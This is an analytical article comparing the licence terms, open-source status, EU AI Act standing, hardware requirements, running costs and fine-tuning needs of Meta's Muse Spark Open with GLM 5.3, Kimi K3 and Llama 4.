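The Kimi K3 License, whose full text is on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page on Hugging Face, has a hosting clause very similar to Meta's. Both companies set a threshold of $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Moonshot set its threshold in July 2026, less than three months before Meta did.

Moonshot's license defines "Model as a Service" as giving others access to a language model, for instance over an API, in a way that gives them "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes services that only relay requests to models hosted by others, and products that use the model only within specific features. Affiliates' revenue counts, and the 12-month period can start at any time.

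Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM 5.3, uses the same definition with the same two exclusions, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT company noze. But Z.ai's threshold is $10 billion, 500 times as high. A company above it must pass a security review whose scope and process Z.ai decides. The rest is almost word for word the MIT License, a short and very permissive software license. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, considers the extra clause practically meaningless for his readers because it targets only the largest cloud companies.

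Under both Chinese clauses, a company that has a hosting business and enough revenue needs permission before any commercial use of the model. For example, a large host would need an agreement with Moonshot to use Kimi K3 in the help chatbot on its own website, even if it never sold access to Kimi. Moonshot's exemption for purely internal use doesn't cover a chatbot that answers customers.

Li Zixuan, a Z.ai executive, has described the GLM clause more narrowly than the license does. Li says in IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that only companies that plan to offer GLM 5.3 itself as an outside service need the review. A company with $10 billion in revenue should go by the license, which is stricter.

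Meta may have borrowed Moonshot's definition, as Z.ai seems to have done within weeks. Aleinikov describes the Muse clause as one for "model-as-a-service businesses", the term used in both Chinese licenses. If Meta did borrow the definition, several hard cases about hosting become easier to decide. An accounting program that uses the model to check invoices would be exempt, as would OpenRouter when it only relays requests, and a small subsidiary would have to count its parent's revenue. But a large host might need Meta's permission even for its own help chatbot. Riley's summary suggests it would not, since it mentions only companies that sell the model as a hosted service.

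Moonshot's display rule is much lighter than Meta's. A product has to show the words "Kimi K3" only if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that this rule was Moonshot's only addition to the MIT License for its earlier model, Kimi K2. Moonshot added the hosting clause a year later, so it has been tightening its terms too.

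The Muse entries in the table rely on Riley and Aleinikov, and the GLM entries on noze and Cornelißen.

| | Muse Spark Open | Llama 4 | Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must ask permission** | Larger companies that sell the model as a hosted service | Companies with very many users | Nobody | Very large companies that host models | Larger companies that host models |
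| **What triggers it** | More than $20 million in revenue over 12 months | More than 700 million monthly users in the month before release | Nothing | More than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months | More than $20 million in revenue over 12 months |
| **Attribution** | "Built with Muse Spark Open" in every product | "Built with Llama" in the product, on a website or in documentation | License and notices with copies | License notice with copies | License notice with copies, and "Kimi K3" on screen in very large products |
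| **Forbidden uses** | Military, critical infrastructure, and anything Meta's policy bans | A long list in Meta's policy, including military uses and operating critical infrastructure | None | None reported | Illegal uses only |
| **Rules on outputs** | Not reported | Released models trained on them need names starting with "Llama" | None | None reported | None |

### From counting users to counting revenue

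A cloud host with $50 million in revenue and 3,000 business customers could have offered Llama without asking Meta. Even if each customer's app had 10,000 users and all of them counted toward Llama's user limit, the total would be 30 million, about 4% of that limit. To sell access to Muse Spark Open, the same host needs an agreement with Meta, because its revenue is two and a half times the threshold. It would also need an agreement with Moonshot for Kimi K3, but it could host GLM 5.3 or Glimmer without asking anyone. If the host were based in Paris, it could not use Llama 4, whatever the host's size.

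By contrast, the messaging company Telegram needed Meta's permission to use Llama 4 for anything, because by its own count in March 2025 it had more than a billion monthly users. It could use Muse Spark Open to translate messages inside its app if it displayed the notice and obeyed the use rules, since it wouldn't be selling the model. Apple could put the model in its own products on the same terms.

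The Llama clause kept companies that compete with Meta for people's attention from using the models. According to Riley, the Muse clause does not affect most of those companies and applies to the ones that make money by reselling the model, which fits Meta's wish for a share of that money.

Revenue is also easier to check than user numbers. Companies keep audited financial records, so one with revenue near $20 million will know roughly how close it is to that figure. But there is no standard way to decide whether a person with two accounts, or one who opened an app by accident, counts as a monthly user.

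The new test covers many more companies. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low" and says almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. The criticism applies equally to Meta's threshold.

### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative judges software licenses by the ten criteria in its Open Source Definition. The Muse Model License fails at least three:

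1. **Free redistribution.** Anyone must be able to sell or give away copies as part of a larger software package. The license probably passes, because the hosting clause restricts running the model for others and says nothing, as far as anyone has reported, about selling copies.
2. **Source code.** The release must include the form of the work that a programmer would prefer to modify. This is debatable, since weights are enough for fine-tuning but not for repeating the original training.
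3. **Derived works.** People must be able to make changed versions and share them on the same terms. Meta encourages tuning, so the license probably passes.
4. **Integrity of the author's source code.** A license may require changed versions to have a different name. Nothing reported about the license is a problem here.
5. **No discrimination against persons or groups.** The license fails, because a host with $21 million in revenue needs permission that a host with $19 million does not.
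6. **No discrimination against fields of endeavor.** The bans on military and critical infrastructure uses plainly fail, and the hosting clause restricts a line of business too.
7. **Distribution of license.** Everyone who receives a copy must get the same rights without signing anything else. The license fails for large hosts.
8. **Not specific to a product.** The rights can't depend on the work staying inside a particular product. The license probably passes.
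9. **No restrictions on other software.** The license passes unless it limits how people use outputs to train other models, which is unreported.
10. **Technology neutrality.** A license can't assume a particular kind of interface. A visible notice in every product might fail, since a phone line that answers callers by voice has nowhere to show one.

Apart from that last problem, the notice is compatible with open source. In 2007 the Open Source Initiative approved the Common Public Attribution License, which requires an on-screen credit. The hosting clause and the use bans are clearly incompatible, and Meta would have to remove both for the license to qualify as open source.

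In July 2023 Stefano Maffulli, then the head of the Open Source Initiative, objected to the Llama 2 license because it restricted some commercial users and banned its use for some purposes. Three years later, Meta's license for Muse Spark Open restricts a different set of commercial users and keeps the bans.

The Chinese licenses also fall short of the definition, though by less. As noze points out, Z.ai's security review alone puts GLM 5.3 outside it, because one use requires Z.ai's approval. Kimi K3 falls short because of its hosting clause. Apache 2.0 is the only one of the five licenses that meets the definition.

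### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition, which covers what a developer releases as well as the license. It requires four freedoms, and the Muse license limits at least three of them:

- **Use** for any purpose, without asking permission. This fails because of the bans and the hosting clause.
- **Study** how the system works. Anyone with the weights can examine them, but this freedom also depends on information about the training.
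- **Modify** for any purpose. A hospital may tune the model to read scans, but an army may not tune it to pick targets, so this fails.
- **Share** for any purpose. Meta's bans still apply to people who receive copies, so this fails too.

The definition also requires a developer to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta mentions no release of its training code or data in its announcement, so Muse Spark Open would very likely fail to meet the definition even if Meta licensed it under Apache 2.0. Glimmer may fail for the same reason, although its license is open source. OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, was one of the few models that passed when the Open Source Initiative tested its definition.

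Meta rejects this definition. When the definition came out, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that there was "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions did not capture the complexity of AI models. That is a fair point about training data, which open source advocates themselves disagree about, but it is a poor defense of the Muse license because the bans and the hosting clause would fail even the definition that programmers have used for ordinary software since 1998.

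### Are these licenses defensible?

Software companies had this argument with cloud hosts long before Meta did. In 2021 Elastic took its search engine off Apache 2.0, complaining that Amazon was selling the software as a service. The complaint was reasonable, but the restriction led Amazon to develop the last Apache version into a strong competitor, OpenSearch. Elastic added an open source license again in 2024.

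Hosts can't easily do to Meta what Amazon did to Elastic. Amazon's engineers could continue Elastic's work from the published code, but a host with Muse Spark Open's weights can only tune the model, and would need an enormous training budget to produce the next Muse. The hosts' best response is to offer another model. GLM 5.3 has easier terms for nearly all of them and scores 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 39 for Muse Spark Open, though Aleinikov reports that it costs more than twice as much per task.

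A more practical defense of clauses aimed at large companies is that they do little harm to everyone else. This is a good defense of GLM 5.3, which noze says works like MIT-licensed software for an ordinary company. It is weaker for Muse Spark Open, because a tutoring startup can ignore Meta's hosting clause but still has to display the notice and check the list of banned uses.

Z.ai can also defend its clause on safety grounds. GLM 5.3 is very good at finding security flaws, and Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks for extra safety work. But the review seems a weak safeguard, because the companies that must undergo it, such as Amazon and Microsoft, already have large security teams, while a criminal who downloads the weights needs no one's approval. The best argument for the review is that the biggest cloud providers could give the most people access to the model.

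Critics reasonably argue that custom licenses waste time. A company that uses three models under three custom licenses has to read all of them, and read them again when a new version comes out. Even noze, which thinks the GLM clause is harmless to most companies, advises recording it in a compliance register. Cornelißen gives similar advice because Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the ordinary MIT License, and a team could easily assume that the same terms apply to both models.

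Meta promotes Muse Spark Open as an American model, but its license bars US weapons makers from using it, while Kimi K3's license does not. Security rules and politics would probably still keep these companies from using Kimi K3 because it is Chinese, which leaves them with a closed model or a weaker open one.

On balance, the hosting clause is easier to defend than the use bans, which burden law-abiding companies and will hardly stop a criminal.

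### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from the first two requirements. Under Article 54, such providers outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. Neither exemption covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm.

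To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a license may require credit and may require people who share the model to keep the same or comparable terms. It can't demand payment, limit the model to research or noncommercial use, forbid distribution, restrict use above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial license for particular uses. The Commission accepts some safety-based bans if they are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

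There appears to be no official ruling on whether the Muse license meets these guidelines, so its status has to be inferred. The notice is acceptable because it is a form of credit. The hosting clause almost certainly violates the guidelines because it requires a separate commercial license for a particular use, and that alone should disqualify Meta from the exemption.

The Commission might accept the use bans. It could consider a narrow ban on operating power grids a proportionate safety measure, although a ban on everything an electricity company does would be harder to justify. The Commission is more lenient here than the Open Source Initiative, which rejects bans on any field of use, however dangerous.

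The same reasoning rules out Kimi K3 and Llama, whose 700-million-user limit is the kind of threshold the guidelines exclude, but Apache 2.0 qualifies. Z.ai could argue that its security review is a safety measure, but a review that depends on a company's revenue looks discriminatory.

Even a better license might not have helped Meta, because Muse Spark Open may count as a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each training token, so with 42 billion active parameters the model would reach the limit at:

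10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 40 trillion tokens

In 2025, Meta reported using about that many for Llama 4 Scout, a much smaller model, and later stages of training add to the total. Meta could try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same difficulty for Muse Spark 1.3, since the exemption stops "exactly where frontier models start".

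If Meta lost the exemption, it would have to do some extra paperwork, as it already must for its closed models in Europe. This wouldn't stop a Berlin company from using Muse Spark Open. The company would benefit slightly, because Meta would have to tell it what the model can and can't do. A restriction like Llama 4's would be far more serious for the company.

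## What it takes to run the model

The Berlin company may download Muse Spark Open, but running it takes about half a terabyte of fast memory for the compressed version and 1.6 TB for the full one. The smallest setup that Meta and Apple have demonstrated is a pair of top-end Mac Studio desktops, which will almost certainly cost more than $22,000. In a month of nonstop use, that pair would generate about as much text as a hosted service sells for $275. A hosted service therefore makes more sense for most people, unless they have a reason, such as privacy, to run the model on their own machines.

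### Why every parameter has to be in memory

Experts that aren't used for one token still have to stay in memory, because the next token may require them. The model also selects experts separately in each layer, as Owen explains, citing Hugging Face's launch post. Fernandez counts 62 layers, so each token involves dozens of selections that nobody can predict.

Loading each expert from disk when the model needs it would be far too slow. The experts hold about 97% of the parameters, according to Owen, so the eight used in each layer for each token account for roughly 25 billion of the 42 billion active parameters. In the compressed format, those 25 billion parameters take up 14 GB. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB a second, so each token would take two seconds and a 500-word answer more than 20 minutes. The memory of an M5 Ultra, the chip in the newest Mac Studio, delivers 14 GB in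 about 12 milliseconds.

Keeping some experts in memory and the rest on disk can still be slow. OakMind AI's *Kimi K3 NVFP4* describes an experimental version of Moonshot's larger model that works this way. In a short test, the expert it needed was missing from memory about 80% of the time. With a prompt of only 129 tokens, the first token of the answer took about 6.5 minutes.

### How much memory each version needs

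The BF16 version stores each parameter in 2 bytes:

816 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.63 TB

NVFP4 stores each parameter in 4 bits, but every group of 16 parameters also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which records roughly how large the numbers in the group are. That adds half a bit per parameter:

816 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 459 GB

Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA on Mac* (2026) gives the actual figure as about 493 GB. The most likely explanation for the extra 34 GB is that Meta compressed only the experts. If the other 3% of the parameters stayed at 16 bits, the experts would take 445 GB and the rest 49 GB, for a total of 494 GB.

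Developers often leave the most sensitive parts of a model uncompressed. For example, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-NVFP4A16 (calibrated)*, a compressed copy of Meta's smaller model, keeps its image-processing parts at 16 bits. These parts are a small share of the weights, and using 4-bit arithmetic for them would reduce accuracy too much to justify the time saved.

The reported minimum for NVFP4 is higher still, at 700 GB, because memory has to hold more than the weights. The model also keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token it has processed so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. Owen puts the cache at about 250 KB per token. A 20-page report of 13,000 tokens needs about 3 GB, but a full context of a million tokens needs 266 GB.

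A server with 700 GB of memory has about 207 GB left after loading the weights. That is enough for eight programmers who each have 100,000 tokens of code open, and it leaves a little for other working memory. It isn't enough for one full-length context unless the user also compresses the cache. For anyone who wants the model for its million-token window, 800 GB is a sensible minimum.

For BF16, Fernandez gives Meta's minimum as 2 TB, which leaves roughly 370 GB for the cache and everything else.

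### Apple's tests on Mac Studios

Apple published its speed tests on October 15, the day of the release. It ran the 4-bit weights in MLX, its software for running models on its own chips, with contexts of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens. With the shorter context (about 6,000 words) and 128 tokens to generate, two M5 Ultra Mac Studios produced 24.99 tokens per second and four produced 36.73, both faster than most people read.

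Apple tried two ways of splitting the model. In pipeline parallelization, the first Mac runs the first half of the layers and passes the result to the second Mac, which runs the rest. This is simple, but only one Mac works on a request at a time, so a single request goes no faster than it would on one machine with enough memory. In tensor parallelization, each Mac holds a slice of every layer and they all work at once, but they have to exchange results many times per token.

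The exchanges depend on a fast link. The Macs are connected by Thunderbolt cables and use RDMA, which lets one computer read another's memory directly. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that, on the previous generation of Macs, Kimi K2 ran at 25 tokens per second with RDMA and 5 without it.

#### How close the Macs came to their limit

Willison, in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, describes two stages in answering a prompt. The computer first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer one token at a time. In the second stage, it has to read all the active parameters from memory for each token, so the speed of the memory sets a ceiling. At 4.5 bits each, 42 billion parameters take about 24 GB:

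1,200 GB per second ÷ 24 GB per token ≈ 50 tokens per second

By this estimate, two Macs reading at once could reach 100 tokens per second and four could reach 200. Apple's pair reached a quarter of the estimated speed for two Macs, and its group of four reached less than a fifth of the estimate for four.

The ceiling is probably lower than that. If Meta compressed only the experts, the other 17 billion active parameters take 2 bytes each, and the computer has to read about 49 GB per token. That puts the ceiling at about 49 tokens per second for two Macs and 98 for four. Apple's pair reached half of its ceiling. A single machine can get closer. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, a user reports 12 tokens per second from a 32-billion-parameter model on a small desktop computer, and another user calculates that computer's ceiling at about 17.

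Communication between the Macs probably explains much of the gap. Each token took 40 milliseconds on two Macs and 27 on four. If the reading divides evenly among the Macs and the rest of the time is fixed, each token needs about 51 milliseconds of reading in total and 14 of overhead. Eight Macs would then reach about 48 tokens per second, and adding more could never raise the speed above 70. Two measurements are weak evidence for a formula, but a buyer shouldn't expect twice as many Macs to give twice the speed.

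#### What the tests leave out

The tests were short. At 25 tokens per second, the model writes 128 tokens in about five seconds, while a coding agent might work for hours. Even the longer context, 65,536 tokens, is about 6% of the model's maximum.

Longer contexts slow the model down because the computer has to read the cache as well as the weights. oMLX is a program for running models on Macs. In results published by its developers, a much smaller model on an M3 Max chip wrote 71 tokens per second with a context of about 1,000 tokens, 36 with 64,000 and 10 with 128,000. Two M5 Ultra Macs have enough memory for Muse Spark Open's full context, but reading a 266 GB cache for every token would limit them to less than 8 tokens per second.

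Apple measured speed and power but not the quality of the answers. Its power figure, a peak of about 300 watts per M5 Ultra Mac, comes from two smaller models running on a single machine.

Muse Spark Open also reasons before it answers, and users can reduce the reasoning but not switch it off. If the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a short reply, someone running it on two Macs waits two minutes. Aleinikov reports a hosted speed of 102 tokens per second, which would cut the wait to about 30 seconds.

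### Macs, servers and rental prices

By late October, Apple had not announced a price for the 512 GB Mac Studio. Fernandez expected it by the end of that month, and Voorhees (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*, at the end of the year. The base M5 Ultra model costs $5,499, but Voorhees puts the 256 GB version, with 2 TB of storage, at over $11,000. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* expected a single Mac that could run very large models to cost more than $20,000.

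A buyer who can't wait could link four 256 GB Macs. Each would hold only 123 GB of the weights, so this group should be as fast as Apple's four. It would cost at least $44,000, about the same as two 512 GB machines at $22,000 each.

Companies more often run models of this size on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and a standard server holds eight. An older server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, slightly less than the 700 GB minimum. Eight H200s have about 1.1 TB, enough for the NVFP4 weights, but they lack circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so they wouldn't get the format's full speed. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, have those circuits.

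Hugging Face demonstrated the NVFP4 version on eight B200s and the BF16 version on 32 H200s. Owen points out that these are examples, not minimum requirements, and the BF16 example has more than twice the memory that Meta recommends. Newer chips hold more memory, so a single server with eight of AMD's MI350s has about 2.3 TB, enough for the BF16 version. PyTorch says Meta has optimized the model for AMD and Intel hardware, among others.

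The rental figures in the table are based on $5 an hour for a B200 and $3 for an H200, typical prices at specialist cloud companies in 2025. Prices change quickly, so a current quote is a more reliable basis for planning a purchase.

| Setup | Memory | Version | Reported speed for one user | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 512 GB Mac Studios | 1 TB | NVFP4 | 25 tokens per second | Unannounced in late October, probably $22,000 to $40,000 or more |
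| Four 256 GB Mac Studios | 1 TB | NVFP4 | About 37, if they match Apple's four | At least $44,000 |
| Eight B200 GPUs | 1.4 TB | NVFP4 | Not reported | About $29,000 a month to rent |
| 32 H200 GPUs | 4.5 TB | BF16 | Not reported | About $69,000 a month to rent |
| Hosted API | None | Host's choice | 102 tokens per second | $1.25 per million input tokens, $4.25 per million output tokens |

### Smaller versions

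People who can't afford a terabyte of memory can use a version that stores parameters in fewer bits. Unsloth's converted copy includes UD-Q4_K_XL, which uses about 4 bits for most parameters. It saves little space compared with NVFP4, but it runs in llama.cpp, which works on many kinds of hardware and can split a model between a GPU and ordinary memory.

At 3 bits per parameter, the weights would take about 306 GB and fit on one 512 GB Mac. At 2 bits, they would take 204 GB and might fit on a 256 GB Mac with a short context. Real files would be somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors and may leave some layers uncompressed.

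The main worry with compressing the model is lost quality. Owen reports that Hugging Face considers the loss from NVFP4 negligible, but he gives no scores, and there appear to be no published measurements for 2-bit or 3-bit versions of this model. Experience with other models is mixed. In January 2025, Unsloth shrank DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, from 720 GB to 131 GB, and the result could still write a playable copy of the game Flappy Bird. But writing one small program doesn't show that a model can be trusted with a company's code.

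Small losses in accuracy matter more for agents than for chatbots because errors accumulate. Suppose a coding task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps finishes 61% of such tasks. If compression raises the rate to 2%, it finishes 36%. Muse Spark Open can correct some of its own mistakes, so the real difference should be smaller, but it is worth testing a 2-bit version on long tasks before adopting it.

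A smaller model is often the better choice. Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, needs about 20 GB in a 4-bit format and runs on a good laptop. In Apple's test on a single Mac, the 128-billion-parameter Mistral Medium 3.5 used 158 GB with a context of 65,536 tokens.

### How much memory GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 need

GLM 5.3 needs slightly less memory than Muse Spark Open, and Kimi K3 needs more than three times as much. Aleinikov calculates that GLM 5.3 fits on one server with eight H200s when its weights are stored in FP8, which uses 8 bits per parameter. If GLM 5.3 has 744 billion parameters, like its predecessor GLM 5.2, its FP8 weights take about 744 GB.

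Muse Spark Open would take 816 GB at 8 bits and fit on the same server, but Meta didn't publish an FP8 version. A company that owns eight H200s can therefore run GLM 5.3 at higher precision without converting anything.

The difference matters more on a Mac. At 4.8 bits per parameter, the average in Muse Spark Open's NVFP4 version, GLM 5.2 would need about 450 GB, which leaves some room on a 512 GB machine. Muse Spark Open needs 493 GB, which leaves almost no room after accounting for the operating system and the cache. MacStories describes one user who ran GLM 5.2 on a single M3 Ultra Mac at up to 17 tokens per second. GLM 5.2 is the more practical model for someone who can buy only one Mac.

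Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take about 1.6 TB of memory even in NVFP4. A server with eight B200s has 1.4 TB, so a company needs at least two such servers or one with chips that have more memory. The same Mac user ran Kimi K3 at up to 3 tokens per second, presumably by compressing it very heavily or reading parts of it from disk.

As a hosted service, Muse Spark Open is also faster than GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which Aleinikov lists at 67 and 43 tokens per second. A task on the Artificial Analysis index costs $0.84 with Muse Spark Open and about $2 with either of the others. Muse Spark Open's price per token is almost the same as GLM 5.3's, but it generates about half as many tokens.

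### Buying Macs or paying by the token

Two Macs that write 25 tokens per second without a pause produce about 65 million tokens in 30 days:

25 × 86,400 seconds × 30 ≈ 65 million

Fernandez found that Together AI, Fireworks and OpenRouter all charge $1.25 per million input tokens, $0.15 per million cached input tokens, and $4.25 per million output tokens. At these rates, 65 million output tokens cost about $275.

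At 300 watts each, the Macs would also use about 430 kilowatt-hours of electricity in the month, which costs $73 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. After paying for electricity, the owner saves about $200 a month. At that rate, the pair takes more than 16 years to pay for itself if it costs $40,000, or about nine years if it costs $22,000. Even in nine years, the Macs will be badly out of date.

This comparison leaves out input, which can cost more than output when an agent works on a large codebase. An agent sends the conversation back to the model at every step, and the host charges for it each time, at the lower cached rate. If the model reads one new token and 20 cached ones for each token it writes, the hosted bill doubles to about $550 a month, and a $40,000 pair of Macs pays for itself in about seven years. The actual payback would take longer, because the Macs can't write while they are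 reading the new tokens.

Few owners would keep the Macs busy all month. A programmer who has the model write continuously for two hours on each of 20 working days generates 3.6 million tokens, which cost about $15 from a host. For $40,000, a host would run nearly 48,000 tasks like those in Artificial Analysis's tests.

### What batching changes

Hosts can charge so little because they answer many users at once, which is called batching. After a computer reads a layer of the model from memory to compute one user's next token, it can use that layer for other users' tokens before reading the next one. Batching slows each response a little but greatly increases total output.

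Small batches help a mixture-of-experts model less than a dense one, because different requests need different experts. If eight requests each choose 8 of 256 experts at random, together they need about 57 different experts. The computer then reads about seven times as much expert data to write eight times as many tokens, so almost all of the gain comes from the parts of the model that every token uses. With those parts at 16 bits, Muse Spark Open's total output should be about 2.9 times as high with eight requests as with one. oMLX measured a similar gain with the smaller model on the M3 Max, from 71 tokens per second with one request to 191 with eight.

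A similar gain on two Mac Studios would raise their output to about 67 tokens per second, worth $735 a month at hosted rates. A $40,000 pair would pay for itself in about five years if a team kept it busy day and night. But each of the eight users would get only about 8 tokens per second, which is very slow for a model that reasons before it answers.

When the computer processes 256 requests at once, it reads nearly every expert, but it uses each one for about eight requests. It therefore reads less than 2 GB of weights per token, compared with 49 GB for a single request. A large host can fill batches of this size, unlike a small office.

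NVIDIA advertises up to 50,000 tokens per second per GPU, and up to 600 per second per user, on its GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked GPUs. A host is unlikely to reach both maximums at once. If all 50,000 were output tokens, one GPU would produce $765 worth of text an hour at current prices. If that were normal, hosts would be cutting their prices quickly, so the figure probably includes input tokens or assumes unusually favorable conditions.

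Renting a server can make sense for a large company. Renting eight B200s for $29,000 a month costs as much as 6.8 billion hosted output tokens. To break even on output alone, the company would have to generate about 2,600 tokens per second around the clock, enough for 65 people to each receive 40 tokens per second. A company with thousands of programmers, or with agents that work through the night, might generate that much, but a company with 50 employees almost certainly wouldn't.

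### Why privacy may still justify owning the machines

A court might order a law firm to keep certain documents on its own premises, so the firm can't send them to a host. It can instead run Muse Spark Open on two Macs in a locked room, and no document leaves the building. At $40,000, this may be cheap compared with paying a junior lawyer to read 100,000 pages.

Users who run the model on their own hardware also control which version they use. A hosting company can drop a model or switch to a more compressed copy to save money, so a laboratory that needs to repeat an analysis in three years would be safer with its own files and hardware. A research ship with a poor internet connection may have to run the model on board.

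Someone has to maintain the machines, though. Geerling reports in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that he couldn't install a Mac system upgrade by remote command and had to click through the screens instead. His Macs also crashed when he linked them over Thunderbolt without RDMA. Fernandez says that teams often budget for hardware but forget monitoring, backups and the time it takes to diagnose slowdowns. If either Mac in a pair fails, the model stops.

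Buying the Macs makes most sense for an organization that can't let its data leave the building and has already found that smaller models aren't good enough. Many other organizations that worry about privacy don't need them. A company that only wants to keep its data away from other customers could rent a private server, although the cloud company would still control the hardware and the building that houses it. A doctor's office that wants to summarize letters could run Glimmer on one ordinary computer.

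## What it takes to adapt the model, and what the license says about the result

Retraining all of Muse Spark Open takes at least 93 data-center GPUs, but many users can get what they want by writing better instructions, which costs a few cents. LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, is a middle option that can probably run on a single eight-GPU server. It is unclear from the reported license clauses what developers may call the adapted model, or whether they may train other models on Muse Spark Open's outputs.

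### Prompting

Prompting changes the text the model receives but not its weights. An insurance company might begin a request with its claims rules and ten example answers. The model uses them only for that request, so the company has to send them again with the next one.

Sending the rules with each request is cheap. At the usual hosted price, 20,000 tokens of rules cost 2.5 cents to send, or 0.3 cents if the host has them cached. Over 10,000 requests, that is $250 without caching or $30 with it. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compared five hosts the day after the release, and only Nebius had no listed price for cached tokens, so an insurer with long rules should ask about that first.

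Prompting also works with tools. Meta connected the model to Muse Code, its coding tool, and had it fix bugs and add features in Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon. In another test, the model used the video editor DaVinci Resolve to look through footage for the strongest moments and crop them to a vertical format. Meta mentions no extra training for either job.

### Full fine-tuning

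Sometimes instructions aren't enough. A bank with millions of lines of code in an obscure in-house language can't fit everything the model needs to learn about that language into a prompt. It could instead use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. For each token in an example, the training program computes the probability the model gave that token, then adjusts the parameters to raise it.

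A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with another question, as if it were writing a quiz, but after supervised fine-tuning it answers the question (Argonne National Laboratory slides, 2026). Muse Spark Open already answers questions, so the bank would be teaching it something narrower.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, and it needs far more memory than running the model does:

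| What the GPUs hold | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 1.6 TB |
| Gradients, the adjustment each example calls for | 2 | 1.6 TB |
| A more precise copy of the weights | 4 | 3.3 TB |
| Two running averages of past gradients | 8 | 6.5 TB |
| **All of it** | **16** | **13.1 TB** |

The precise copy is needed because a single adjustment is often too small to change a 16-bit number. The running averages smooth out differences between examples. The last two rows together are called the optimizer state.

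An H200 has 141 GB of memory:

13,056 GB ÷ 141 GB ≈ 92.6, so at least 93 GPUs

The mixture-of-experts design doesn't help much here. One token uses only a few experts, but thousands of examples use nearly all of them.

At eight GPUs per server, 93 GPUs means 12 servers, which would leave less than 500 GB for activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps while it works out the gradients. Sixteen servers, with 128 GPUs and 18 TB of memory, would be more realistic. No single GPU can hold the whole model, so the program has to divide it. Baseten describes how PyTorch does this with fully sharded data parallel, which splits the weights, gradients and optimizer state across the GPUs. With 128 GPUs, each would hold about 102 GB of this data.

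A team can also move the optimizer state into the servers' ordinary memory when the GPUs aren't using it. Fireworks AI cut peak GPU memory by more than 40% this way on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, without slowing training. The same saving would reduce the number of GPUs from 93 to about 56, but it may not be achievable on a model 27 times larger.

### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones, called an adapter. If a layer contains a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, or 64 million numbers, LoRA can add two thin grids, one of 8,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,000. Their product is a correction for all 64 million weights, but together they contain only 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

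An adapter for Muse Spark Open with 1 billion parameters, which is generous, would need 16 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. The frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state, but they still take up 1.63 TB in BF16, about 99% of the total. They have to stay in memory because training runs every example through the whole model to work out how to adjust the adapter.

*LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, reported the same result for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. LoRA reduced training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of GPT-3's weights alone at 2 bytes per parameter.

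To save much more memory, a developer has to compress the frozen weights. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes doing this with a model almost as large as Muse Spark Open. Most of the experts were stored in 4 bits, while the adapter and the more sensitive layers stayed at 16. Fireworks AI reports that compressing the experts let it train an adapter for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on one eight-GPU server.

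Muse Spark Open is smaller than Kimi K2.5, so it should also fit on eight H200s. Its NVFP4 weights and a 16 GB adapter take up about 509 GB, which leaves roughly 600 GB free. The H200's lack of 4-bit circuits matters less here, because the training program converts each expert back to 16 bits before using it. Two 512 GB Mac Studios also have enough memory in principle, but training would be far slower because they have much less computing power.

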